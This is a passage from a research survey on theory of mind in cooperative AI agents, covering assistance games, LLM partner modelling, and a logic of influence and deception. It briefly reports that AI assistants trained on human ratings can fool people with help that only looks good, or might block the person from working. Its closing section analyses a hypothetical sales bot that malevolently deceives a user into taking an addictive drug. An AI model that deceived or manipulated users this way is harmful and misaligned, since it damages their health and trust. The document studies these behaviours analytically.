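Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built an agent that does this. Active inference is a theory on which agents act both to get the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty about the world. The agent scores each plan on both counts and prefers plans with a low score, or *expected free energy*. Pitliya and colleagues gave it one set of beliefs about itself and the world, and another about its partner's situation and what the partner believes about the world. It plans as follows:

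1. It predicts what its partner will do, given the partner's beliefs and goals.
2. It works out how that would change the world, and evaluates its own possible actions in the changed world.
3. It predicts what each of them would then observe and come to believe.
4. It repeats these steps up to three moves ahead, and then works backwards to choose its first move.

The researchers tested the agent on a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents had to swap corners, and if they met in the middle they both got stuck permanently. Two ordinary agents took the shortest route and collided. When one agent could model the other, it expected its partner to go through the middle and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. Two ordinary agents both went for it, and one got nothing. The agent that could model its partner left that apple to it, tried a different corner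 and found another apple.

Neither task required the agent to adopt its partner's goal. It pursued only its own corner or apple, and it kept out of its partner's way because a collision or a lost race would have left it worse off. Castelfranchi calls this weak social action. The agent did not have to infer its partner's goal because the researchers supplied it. They report illustrative runs without averages or statistical tests, so the study shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

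### Helping without knowing what the person wants

A more general framework, the *assistance game*, puts the helper's uncertainty at the centre. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. The two players try to maximize

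J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(s, a_person, a_assistant; θ) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t, s is the state of the world, θ is what the person wants, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The assistant cannot see θ and has to infer it from what the person does. It can still be useful before it is sure.

Suppose Sam can either put the stockpot on or slice onions. The pot is worth 10 if Priya is making soup, but if she is making salad it takes up space she needs and is worth −10. Sliced onions are worth 6 either way. After she takes one onion, the pot has an expected value of about 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 10, or roughly 4.5, so he should slice onions. After she takes two, the expected value rises to about 7.5, so he should put the pot on. As *MindZero* (2026) points out, an assistant can give little help if it infers the goal too late, and it loses a lot if it commits too early and has to change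 course.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that assistance games avoid a problem with the usual way of training AI assistants. Assistants are usually rewarded for answers that people rate highly, but people can give high ratings to help that only looks good. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what she really wants. The assistant and the person must also share the same reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own contribution might stop the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

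Earlier assistance games had a handful of possible goals, such as which gemstone to collect. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the block-building game Minecraft, where the goal was one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Their assistant used one neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and planned from these predictions. Working with a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%.

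Real players then built the same house alone, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Some were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others.

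The same project produced strong evidence against simple versions of noisy rationality. The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, and one candidate was a program that worked toward the finished house with some randomness. It predicted real players' moves badly and worked much too fast, completing 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players and completed 26% in that time. Noisy rationality may predict a person's next action poorly even if it is good enough for guessing which of two dishes she is making.

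### Goals that nobody listed

Lim's and Wu's cooks chose from a short list of jobs that the researchers had written in advance. Later systems handle larger teams and a wider range of goals. In *TOM2C*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained agents to work in teams of more than three. Each agent learned to estimate what its teammates could see, then which targets they would choose, and then which teammates were worth messaging. Wang and colleagues criticize Lim's method because it needs a model of the partner and was tried on a fairly simple task, and Wu's because it assumes that the environment comes with an ordered set of jobs. Their own method also has a requirement. It needs the teammates' true goals during training, because the agents learn to infer goals by comparing their guesses with the true ones.

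Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped the fixed list of possible goals. Their robot watches a person cook and listens to vague requests such as "I want a quick Italian dinner". A language model proposes dishes that fit the person's actions and requests, and revises its proposals as the person continues. The robot plans a few steps ahead and picks actions that suit the most likely dishes.

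It asks a question when its uncertainty is greater than the cost of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally likely. The cost is high just after a question and then falls. With two dishes, this means it asks when entropy, as a share of its maximum, exceeds the cost. Sam's uncertainty on this scale is about 0.85 after one onion and about 0.54 after two. If the cost of interrupting is 0.7, he should ask after the first onion but not after the second.

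In simulated cooking and a small trial with a real robot, this method made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language. It depends on the language model to propose the right dish. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also based REVOIR, their question-asking assistant, on an assistance game with goals written in ordinary language. They deliberately gave it a model of the user that differed from the simulated user in the tests, which is a fairer test than giving it an exact model. Other researchers now use language models as the partners themselves.

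### Thinking about what the partner thinks

So far, Sam has treated Priya as if she ignores him, but she may be watching him too. Each might leave the onions alone, thinking the other is about to slice them. To sort this out, each has to think about what the other thinks.

Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, explain why this quickly becomes too hard to compute. Sam's belief about the two dishes is a single number between 0 and 1. Priya cannot see that number, so her belief about it has to assign a probability to every value it could take. His belief about hers would have to assign a probability to every probability distribution she might hold, and so on.

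Planning also takes much more computation when each agent has to consider what everyone might do. In Pitliya's corner-swapping task, an agent had nine possible actions and looked three steps ahead, so it would have 729 sequences to consider on its own, 531,441 with one partner and about 387 million with two. Her program reduces the computation by dropping unlikely branches early, but the amount still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

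There is also a limit on what any fast method can guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly while the person's wants change. If the person can want ten different things and each player has ten actions, there are already 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The paper gives fast learning methods that in the long run achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's score. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A particular kitchen may be much easier than the worst case, but the 63% guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which real people will not do.

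One response is to stop after a few levels of mind reading. Lim and colleagues used one level and cite earlier studies in which one or two were enough for people. Yuan and colleagues found a way to add another level with little computation. If Sam and Priya start from the same known probabilities, and she updates hers by Bayes' rule from actions they can both see, he can work out what she believes, so he needs only one number for her belief instead of a range of possible values.

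Their agents learned to make this estimate in training, where partners revealed their private information and a rough version of their beliefs. After training, the agents had to rely on observation. In a kitchen game and an appointment-scheduling game, they did nearly as well as the best existing methods, some of which relied on a shared controller. They also coped much better than any of those methods when the researchers regrouped the agents with new partners. Wu and colleagues expect that larger groups will have to rely partly on conventions and hierarchies to coordinate. A head chef, for example, can assign the dishes so that the cooks don't have to infer who is making what.

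### One action, several explanations

The same behaviour fits many pairs of goals and beliefs. This is the *identification problem*, and more computing power would not solve it. When Priya opens the left-hand cupboard, she may want rice and think the rice is there, or want pasta and think the pasta is there. If she would be equally likely to open it in either case, Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. Their ratio doesn't change, so Sam can't learn which she wants even if he watches her open the cupboard a hundred times.

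The problem also arises when inferring how much someone wants something. In the formula for noisy rationality, only the product of β and Q matters. If Priya wanted the soup twice as much but was half as reliable, the probability of each of her actions would stay the same. An observer therefore cannot tell from her choices alone whether she wants the soup a lot but chooses carelessly, or wants it less and chooses carefully.

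The models above avoid the problem by fixing either the beliefs or the goals in advance. Ullman's viewers knew that the agents knew the whole maze, and Lim's and Wu's cooks could see the whole kitchen, so only the goals were in doubt. Pitliya's agent was given its partner's goals and had to track only the partner's beliefs. These are reasonable ways to start, but success in such tests does not show that a program could infer both at once.

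Sam can learn more if the circumstances change, for example by seeing Priya find out that the pasta is now in the right-hand cupboard and watching what she does next. Buttelmann and colleagues used the same idea with toddlers when they varied whether the man had seen his toy being moved.

Goals can be hard to tell apart even when everyone's beliefs are known. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe an "inference ceiling" that arises when one action suits two goals. Suppose an onion is the only sensible next step for soup, while an onion and a lettuce are equally good for salad. If Priya never makes mistakes, she takes an onion with probability 1 when making soup and ½ when making salad. If Sam's prior for soup is b, seeing her take an onion raises it to 2b ÷ (1 + b). A prior of 0.25 rises only to 0.40, so he still thinks salad is more likely.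 In the paper's own example, a robot helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will build that shape wherever the person puts her next block.

Their solution is for the person to choose actions that inform the helper, and for the helper to expect this:

1. A cook who ignored Sam would take either an onion or a lettuce for salad.
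2. A naive helper assumes that Priya is such a cook.
3. Priya knows this, so when she is making salad she takes a lettuce, which nobody would take for soup.
4. Sam expects her to do so, and concludes from an onion that she is making soup.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in one class of games, where each goal can have its own action that reveals it, reasoning as far as the last step already gives the best result the pair could achieve. The pair therefore doesn't need endlessly nested reasoning in those games.

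The obvious danger is that Priya may not be trying to tell Sam anything. If she takes an onion for the salad without thinking of him, he will be confident of the wrong dish. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that she can steer a helper like Sam, whereas with a naive helper she may have no action that would correct its guess. This is a good argument for people who have learned how their assistant interprets them, but a weaker one for first-time users.

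Sam only has to tell apart the goals that call for different help. Rice and pasta both need boiling water, so he can put the kettle on before he knows which one his partner wants. By the time the water boils, she will probably have taken one out of the cupboard. If she hasn't, he can hold up both packets and let her point.

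## Teams of language models that model their partners

Researchers can ask a language model in plain words what its partner will probably do next, and put the answer into the prompt from which it chooses its own move, instead of calculating probabilities as Sam did. This does not always make the agent a better teammate. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that two agents that model each other can still get in each other's way because their orders of mind reading are incompatible.

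### Ringing back after a dropped call

Suppose a phone call between Maya and Leo drops. Both ring back at once, and both get the engaged tone. They will get through only if one rings while the other waits, and they cannot discuss who should do which. Maya's next step depends on how deeply she thinks about Leo:

- *Zero order:* She does not think about Leo's reasoning at all. He rang last time, so she assumes he will ring again, and she waits.
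- *First order:* She takes Leo for a zero-order thinker, who will wait. She therefore rings.
- *Second order:* She takes Leo for a first-order thinker, who will ring because he expects her to wait. She therefore waits.

If both are first-order thinkers, each wrongly assumes that the other thinks one step less, so both ring and get the engaged tone again. Two zero-order thinkers both wait, then both ring, and keep alternating. A zero-order and a second-order thinker also both wait. Maya and Leo get through at the next attempt only if their orders differ by exactly one, because the deeper thinker then predicts the other correctly. Mu and colleagues call such orders *aligned*, so two partners with the same order are misaligned.

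In one game, two language model agents chose A or B at the same time, and each earned 5 points if the choices differed and nothing if they matched. Every game started from a failed round and lasted 15 more, so the highest possible score was 75. The agents also had to get past each other on two small grids and make soup in a symmetrical *Overcooked* kitchen. All of them ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and each pairing played 30 times. In the table, a higher score is better in the choice game, and fewer steps are better in the other tasks. A failed run counts as the maximum number of steps.

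| Orders of the two agents | Choice game (points) | Wider grid (steps, limit 30) | Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | Kitchen (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and zero | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| First and first | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Second and second | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| Zero and second | 0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| Zero and first | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
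| First and second | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

Two agents that chose by coin toss would average 37.5 points in the choice game, so the misaligned pairs did worse than chance. Giving mind reading to both members of a zero-order pair left their score at 0, while giving it to only one of them raised the score to 75.

The tasks make the problem look worse than it usually is. Mu and colleagues started each choice game with a failure and laid out the kitchen symmetrically, so the agents had little besides each other's reasoning to break the tie. When agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option, instead of just the last choice, some misaligned pairs broke the tie by luck and averaged up to 22 points. People have conventions for such cases, so Maya and Leo, for example, could agree that whoever made the original call calls back.

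### Working out how deeply a partner thinks

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent estimates its partner's order of theory of mind as they play. At each step it predicts what a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order partner would do, then compares the three predictions with what the partner does. One version, Follow-the-Leader, relies on the order whose predictions have been wrong least often so far.

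Suppose Maya uses this method and picks the lowest order when there is a tie. She first assumes Leo is a zero-order thinker, expects him to wait, and rings. If he is a zero-order or second-order thinker, he does wait, and they get through. If he is a first-order thinker, he rings too, and they lose one round. Only the first-order prediction was right, so she now expects him to ring again and waits. This matches the adaptive agent's scores of 70 with first-order partners and 75 with the others. If Leo waits, Maya never learns whether he is a zero-order or second-order thinker, but she doesn't need to, because she should ring in either case.

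The method fails when Leo uses it too. Both ring, and each concludes that the other is a first-order thinker. Each then expects the other to ring again, so both wait. Each order has now produced one wrong prediction, so they return to their first guess and the cycle repeats. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0.

A second version, Hedge, avoids this by choosing an order at random. It gives each order a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after a wrong prediction, and picks an order with probability proportional to its weight. After the first failed ring, Maya has a 58% chance of assuming Leo is a first-order thinker and a 21% chance of assuming each of the other orders. She therefore has a 58% chance of waiting and a 42% chance of ringing. If Leo does the same, they have a 49% chance of getting through at the next attempt. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points. With partners of a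 fixed order, Hedge averaged 70 to 73 points, slightly less than Follow-the-Leader, because it sometimes picks the wrong order.

In a harder test, the agents worked in the kitchen with a mixture of partners, including two that were not language models. Agents with a fixed order averaged 56 to 65 steps. The adaptive agents averaged 48 with Follow-the-Leader and 49 with Hedge, but a program that had learned the game by trial and error also averaged 49. Adapting to the partner's order therefore improved the language models' results, but they did not clearly outperform a program that does no explicit mind reading.

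Alignment also stopped predicting success when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the model's answers more random. Pairs of first-order and second-order agents, which are aligned, averaged as little as 46.5 points, while pairs of zero-order and second-order agents averaged at least 64. Random choice would have earned 50. With three options, each choice by the partner has two suitable answers, and a more random partner is harder to predict. The researchers made both changes at once, so their results do not show which mattered more.

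### Predicting a partner and ignoring the prediction

A partner model is useful only if the agent acts on it, which most tests of mind reading in language models do not check. In a typical test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. Language models do well on such questions, but their training data may include many similar stories.

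Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a more basic objection. We assume that a person who answers a question about Sally correctly would also use that knowledge when dealing with Sally, but we cannot assume this of a language model. They therefore distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them.

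The simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a player that always makes the same move, so the best reply never changes. A win earns 1 point and a defeat loses 1, and random play would average 1 point per round less than the best possible play. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves but still scored 0.97 points per round below the best possible play, almost as bad as random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have been only 0.05 points below. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds was 0.08 points below.

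Telling a model its opponent's next move did not fully solve the problem. Llama 3 70B, a later model, still fell 0.24 points short per round with this information. It apparently had trouble reasoning about a long record of earlier rounds.

A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, showed the reverse pattern. When asked, it predicted just 64% of its opponent's moves, yet it fell only 0.07 points short per round. Testing a model with questions can therefore underestimate its ability as well as overestimate it. But the model fell 0.91 points short per round against an opponent that reacted to its previous moves.

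Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some purposes. A manager who asks a model how her staff will react to a pay freeze only wants a prediction, because she will decide what to do herself. An agent sharing a kitchen with a partner must also decide how to act on its prediction.

### When to drop a plan

Suppose an agent's partner is chopping vegetables, so the agent sets off to wash the plates. The partner then puts down the knife and heads for the sink. The agent may realise that its partner now intends to wash the plates and keep going anyway, because it chose its task before the partner switched tasks and nothing prompts it to choose again.

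Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent that stops to reconsider in such cases. It works like this:

1. A small program outside the language model keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing, and updates it by Bayes' rule as the partner moves.
2. Before each update, the program checks how likely the partner's latest movements were on its current best guess. If it checked afterwards, it might already have switched to a guess that explained them, and would miss the contradiction.
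3. If the movements were very unlikely, and the guess had been stable and confident, the program interrupts the agent's current job.
4. The language model chooses a new job, with the updated probabilities in its prompt.

The researchers compared this agent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that does not revise its beliefs in this way. Both used GPT-4o and played with 12 partners that favoured different jobs. In an open kitchen, the new agent correctly identified its partner's job 79% of the time and ProAgent 78%. But even when ProAgent was right about its partner, it chose or continued an unsuitable job in 41% of its decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. With partners that preferred plating and washing, the new agent earned an average reward of 1,533, compared with 732 for ProAgent.

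Goel and colleagues then tested two uses of the probabilities, putting them in the prompt and using them to trigger interruptions. They tried each use alone, both together, and neither. The table shows the average reward in the open kitchen and in a ring-shaped one.

| Kitchen and partners' preferred jobs | Neither | Prompt only | Trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,405 | 1,533 |
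| Open, chopping and potting | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,015 | 1,110 | 1,325 | 1,420 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

In the open kitchen, interrupting the agent helped more than telling it what its partner was doing. In the last row, the agent did best without a partner model, though its reward there varied so much from game to game that this may be chance. The full agent also did slightly worse than ProAgent in the open kitchen with partners that preferred chopping and potting, scoring 337 to ProAgent's 388.

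Frequent replanning worked about as well as modeling the partner. With the plating and washing partners in the open kitchen, an agent that reconsidered every ten steps earned 1,490, but it interrupted itself 43 times per game instead of twice. The partner model mainly reduced calls to the language model. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made little difference in most settings. Agents trained specifically to cooperate in this game usually did better than either. In the ring kitchen with ingredient-fetching partners, one of them earned 1,237, more than twice as much as Goel's agent.

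### Choosing a specialist

Goel's language model still had to pick a suitable job after each interruption. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) avoid this step by preparing the responses in advance. Their agent contains no language model and learns by trial and error.

The researchers first trained a pool of partners with randomly varied rewards, so that the partners developed different habits. They then grouped the partners by how well they played with one another's teammates. For example, if two pairs each deliver 10 soups, and 8 after swapping partners, their similarity is (8 + 8) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.8. For each group, the researchers trained a specialist to play with it and a neural network to predict its members' intentions, such as putting an onion in the pot. They also trained a general network to predict intentions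 across all the groups. At every step with a new partner, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's, and lets that group's specialist play.

The alternative, a single agent trained to play with the whole pool, tends to settle on a compromise that suits everyone moderately well. Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches in seven *Overcooked* kitchens with ten unfamiliar partners. Choosing a specialist did at least as well as the single agent in six of the seven kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In the hardest kitchen, where the researchers tried training pools of 5 to 75, the advantage of choosing a specialist grew with the size of the pool.

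It is less clear that the agent did well because it inferred intentions. The main version distinguished 44 intentions. When Ni and colleagues replaced them with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left, the average score was only slightly lower. Most of the agent's success may therefore come from recognising a style of play, which requires much less mind reading. The test partners also kept the same habits throughout, so the agent never had to deal with a partner who was adapting to it, as Maya does with Leo.

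### Checking an agent's beliefs with logic

A wrong partner model can be worse than none. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to reduce such errors by having agents write down their beliefs, following the BDI model, and checking them for contradictions. A program translated each agent's beliefs about the situation into logic and, if they were inconsistent, explained the problem and let the agent revise them up to three times.

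Three agents had to carry food, medicine and security supplies from a depot to three districts, with seven turns each. Each district started with 100 health points and lost 10 in a round if it had fewer than 10 units of a resource, or 5 if it had 10 to 19. The researchers ran the game with five models, with and without written expectations about teammates, and with and without the checked beliefs.

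GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in all four conditions, so neither addition could improve its results much. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote down only its expectations about teammates, and did worse when it also had to write down and check its own beliefs. Less capable models often mispredicted what their teammates would do, which hurt coordination. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest scorer, improved when it had both additions. Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the extra reasoning can overload a weak model, but they ran no significance tests. None of the five models they tested is newer than 2024.

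The logic check also has a limit that a stronger model would not remove. It can catch an agent that believes it is in two districts at once. But if the food agent wrongly believes that the medical agent is heading north, and its other beliefs are consistent with that, the check does not detect the error.

### Newer models, judged by what they do

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a test that a model cannot pass by answering questions about a story. Two agents running the same model each take on a profession, and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "day". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

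- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "mixture", which suits both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "molecule". The chemist has no reason to think of baking, and the baker can work that out.
- If neither knows, both should choose "day", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in the first two conditions. In the third it struggled until the researchers told it to reflect on what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when one agent knew more than the other, compared with about 6% for random choice. Telling the weaker models to think about their partner often led them to reason from false premises, such as that the partner knew their profession. This instruction therefore seems to help mainly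 models that can already keep track of who knows what.

Each result is based on only ten word lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have made it easier for that model to match each word to its profession. The expected answers are also open to dispute. Two agents that both choose "bread" have met the game's goal, but Rocca and colleagues count this as accidental.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared agents' answers about what their teammates knew with their actions. Teams of agents had to move objects around a simulated house. They had private information and could send only a limited number of messages, and some agents could not enter certain rooms. Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. The researchers had discarded any task that agents could not complete even with all the information, so that failures would reflect poor coordination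 rather than an inability to carry out the task.

On the harder tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63% of the questions correctly but completed only 7% of its attempts, while GPT-5.4 scored 44% and 3%. None of the seven models completed any of these tasks three times out of three. These results seem to confirm Riemer's criticism, but the same gap did not appear on the easier tasks. Gemini-Pro completed 39% of its attempts at those and answered only 28% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Juneja and colleagues had generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that current models, including GPT-5.4, had failed to complete, so low completion rates were to be expected. The results support the claim that answering and acting are separate abilities, but they do not show that models are generally better at answering. The results were published in May 2026 and do not cover models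 released since then.

The researchers examined 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed, but told its teammates only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In eight of the 40, an agent did its own part but never made sure that a teammate who needed the information had it. A joint persistent goal like that of Tambe's programs would have committed each agent to passing on the information, but the agents in the simulated house had to work out who needed to know what.

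## A bot that sells pills: influencing a choice by changing a belief

An apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table. Hugo likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. Vera eats the apple, and Hugo, who can have either of the other two, eats the banana. The example, with the names changed, comes from Lorini and Sartor's *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (2014), which examines how one person can determine what another does and still leave the choice to him. The agents in the simulated house needed to know their teammates' minds to help them. Vera can use the same kind of knowledge to get Hugo to eat what suits her.

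### Seeing to it that Hugo eats the banana

STIT stands for "seeing to it that". In this logic, events can continue from any moment in several ways, known as histories, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. Three operators describe what an agent i does:

- *[i stit] p* means that i sees to it that p. In every history that i's choice leaves open, p is true, whatever the other agents do.
- *[i dstit] p* means that i *deliberatively* sees to it that p. The same condition holds, and there was also a history in which p would have been false.
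- *[i rdstit] p* means that if i's choice is rational, in the sense that it fits i's preferences, then i deliberatively sees to it that p.

Without the extra condition in the deliberative version, Vera would count as seeing to it that two and two make four, because that is true in every history.

It is tempting to define influence as seeing to it that someone else deliberatively does something. Lorini and Sartor prove that nobody can ever do this. If Vera sees to it that Hugo will eat the banana, he eats it in every history that her choice leaves open. But he eats it deliberatively only if one of those histories is one in which he doesn't. They therefore define influence through what he would do if he chose rationally, with X for "at the next moment":

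[i infl j] p = [i stit] X [j rdstit] p

Once Vera has eaten the apple, Hugo can choose the banana or the pear, and only the banana fits his preferences. So in every history still open, he deliberatively eats the banana if he chooses rationally, which means Vera has influenced him to eat it. Lorini and Sartor take their idea of freedom from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that a person acts freely if he would have done otherwise had he chosen to. Hugo is free in this sense, even though anyone who knows his tastes can predict his choice.

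Under this definition, Vera can influence Hugo without knowing what he likes, or even that he is in the room. The definition also covers cases in which she makes no difference. Suppose she eats the pear. Hugo then eats the apple, as he would have done if she had left all three fruits alone, yet by the definition she has influenced him to eat it. Lorini and Sartor offer a stronger notion, which also requires that some other choice of hers would not have led him to the same act. This case still qualifies, because she could have eaten the apple herself. To exclude it, one would have to compare her choice with doing nothing.

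### The message

The 2014 logic marks some of Hugo's choices as rational but contains no beliefs, so it cannot describe someone who leaves the fruit alone and tells Hugo that the apple is rotten. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021), which Lorini and Sartor also worked on, adds beliefs.

In their example, John has back pain and is looking at websites that give medical advice and sell drugs. A bot tells him that a drug will remove all his pain and that he can take it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. John believes this, buys the drug and starts taking it. The bot knows that the drug is addictive and does serious harm. John's wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the cupboard, so he stops taking them. Bonnet and colleagues use words such as "knows" for the bot as shorthand, without claiming that it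 has a mind like John's.

The formula K_i p means that agent i knows p given what i has decided to do, and B_i p means that i believes p. [j rstit] p means that if agent j chooses rationally, j sees to it that p.

| Notion | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | K_i [i dstit] X [j rstit] p | i knowingly and avoidably sees to it that j, if rational, will make p true |
| Persuasion | K_i [i dstit] X B_j p | i knowingly and avoidably sees to it that j will believe p |
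| Deception | Persuasion ∧ B_i X ¬p | i persuades j of p and believes that p will be false |

Persuasion can give John a new belief or keep him from losing an old one. Influence now also requires knowledge, so Vera no longer influences Hugo if she doesn't know he is there. Bonnet and colleagues describe influence as intentional, but the formula requires only that the influencer knows the effect and could have avoided it. A pharmacist who closes for lunch, knowing that a customer will go to her competitor, therefore influences him to go there, even though she would rather he waited.

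They also distinguish several ways of persuading someone without regard for the truth. The examples here vary the story of the bot.

| Kind | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth-talking | Persuasion; i does not know whether p is true or false | The bot repeats a supplier's claim that the drug is safe and has no information about it |
| Malevolent deception | Deception; i believes that believing p will be bad for j | The bot knows that the drug is addictive |
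| Benevolent deception | Deception; i believes that believing p will be good for j | Ann gives John a sugar pill and calls it a strong painkiller, expecting him to feel better |
| Reckless deception | Deception; i does not know whether believing p will be good or bad for j | The bot invents a clinical trial of a drug whose effects it does not know |

In symbols, malevolent deception is deception plus the condition B_i X (B_j p → bad_j). Benevolent deception has good_j in place of bad_j. Reckless deception instead adds the condition that i *knows* neither of these conditionals.

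Because the definitions mix knowledge and belief, a bot that believes its lie will harm John, but is not certain of it, counts as both malevolent and reckless. The problem is worse for smooth-talking. A doctor may honestly believe that a drug will help but be unable to rule out that it won't. She does not know whether her advice is true, so when she persuades her patient, she meets the definition of smooth-talking, which Bonnet and colleagues equate with "bullshitting". They say they want to capture complete uncertainty, which they could do by requiring that the persuader has no *belief* either way.

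### From the message to the pill

John's outcomes have only three values in this logic: good, neutral and bad. An *optimistic* agent picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as the best plausible outcome of any other. A *pessimistic* agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead. Bonnet and colleagues assume that John is an optimist and derive his behaviour roughly like this:

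1. The bot sends its message and knows that John will notice it.
2. John believes that, if the bot recommends the drug, he will be free of pain if he takes it and in pain if he does not. He also believes that he will not become addicted.
3. For John, an outcome is good only if he is neither in pain nor addicted. He therefore believes that taking the drug will be good and that leaving it will not.
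4. If he chooses rationally, as an optimist, he takes the drug.
5. The bot knows all this, and John has the drug and could have left it alone. The bot therefore influences him to take it.
6. The bot also knows that the drug causes addiction and that addiction is bad for John, so it has deceived him malevolently.

The assumption that John is an optimist matters more than it seems. Suppose he sees pain as neutral and addiction as bad, and believes the drug will at least stop the pain.

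| What John thinks of the drug | Taking it: best and worst | Leaving it: best and worst | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe | Good, good | Neutral, neutral | Takes it | Takes it |
| It may be safe or addictive | Good, bad | Neutral, neutral | Takes it | Leaves it |
| It is addictive | Bad, bad | Neutral, neutral | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The bot can persuade an optimistic John if he thinks the drug might be safe and believes nothing else will work. The paper's general theorem likewise requires the persuadee to find it plausible that the recommended action will have a good result and to believe that no other action will. A pessimist is harder to persuade because the bot has to remove all his doubts about addiction.

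### What the derivation assumes

The message has its whole effect in the second step, which is a premise. Before the bot says anything, John already believes that whatever it recommends will work and be safe. Bonnet and colleagues assume this trust rather than derive it from, for example, the design of the website, his earlier purchases or his pain. If John suspects that the bot earns a commission, the premise is false and his action can no longer be derived. The logic therefore explains how a belief leads to an act but not how a message leads to a belief, which is the part that a seller or a regulator would most like to understand.

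Beliefs also don't come in degrees. A history is either plausible to John or not, so he cannot be 60% sure that the drug is safe and become 90% sure after reading a few reviews. Bonnet and colleagues plan to add graded beliefs, which the theory of optimal persuasion depends on.

The lack of degrees makes the agents react strangely to surprises. Suppose John thought it out of the question that Ann would touch his pills. When she removes them, none of the histories he found plausible has happened, so the logic counts every history he cannot rule out as plausible. As a result, he also stops believing that the drug is safe. A real person would more likely be annoyed with Ann and keep trusting the bot.

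The definitions also cover only successful attempts. If the bot sends the same message to Ann and she doesn't believe it, the bot has not deceived her, and the logic has no term for what it did. Prohibiting such messages would require a notion of attempted deception, because a seller could send a million of them and deceive only a few hundred people. Bottazzi and Troquard's logic of help has an operator for trying, which might work here.

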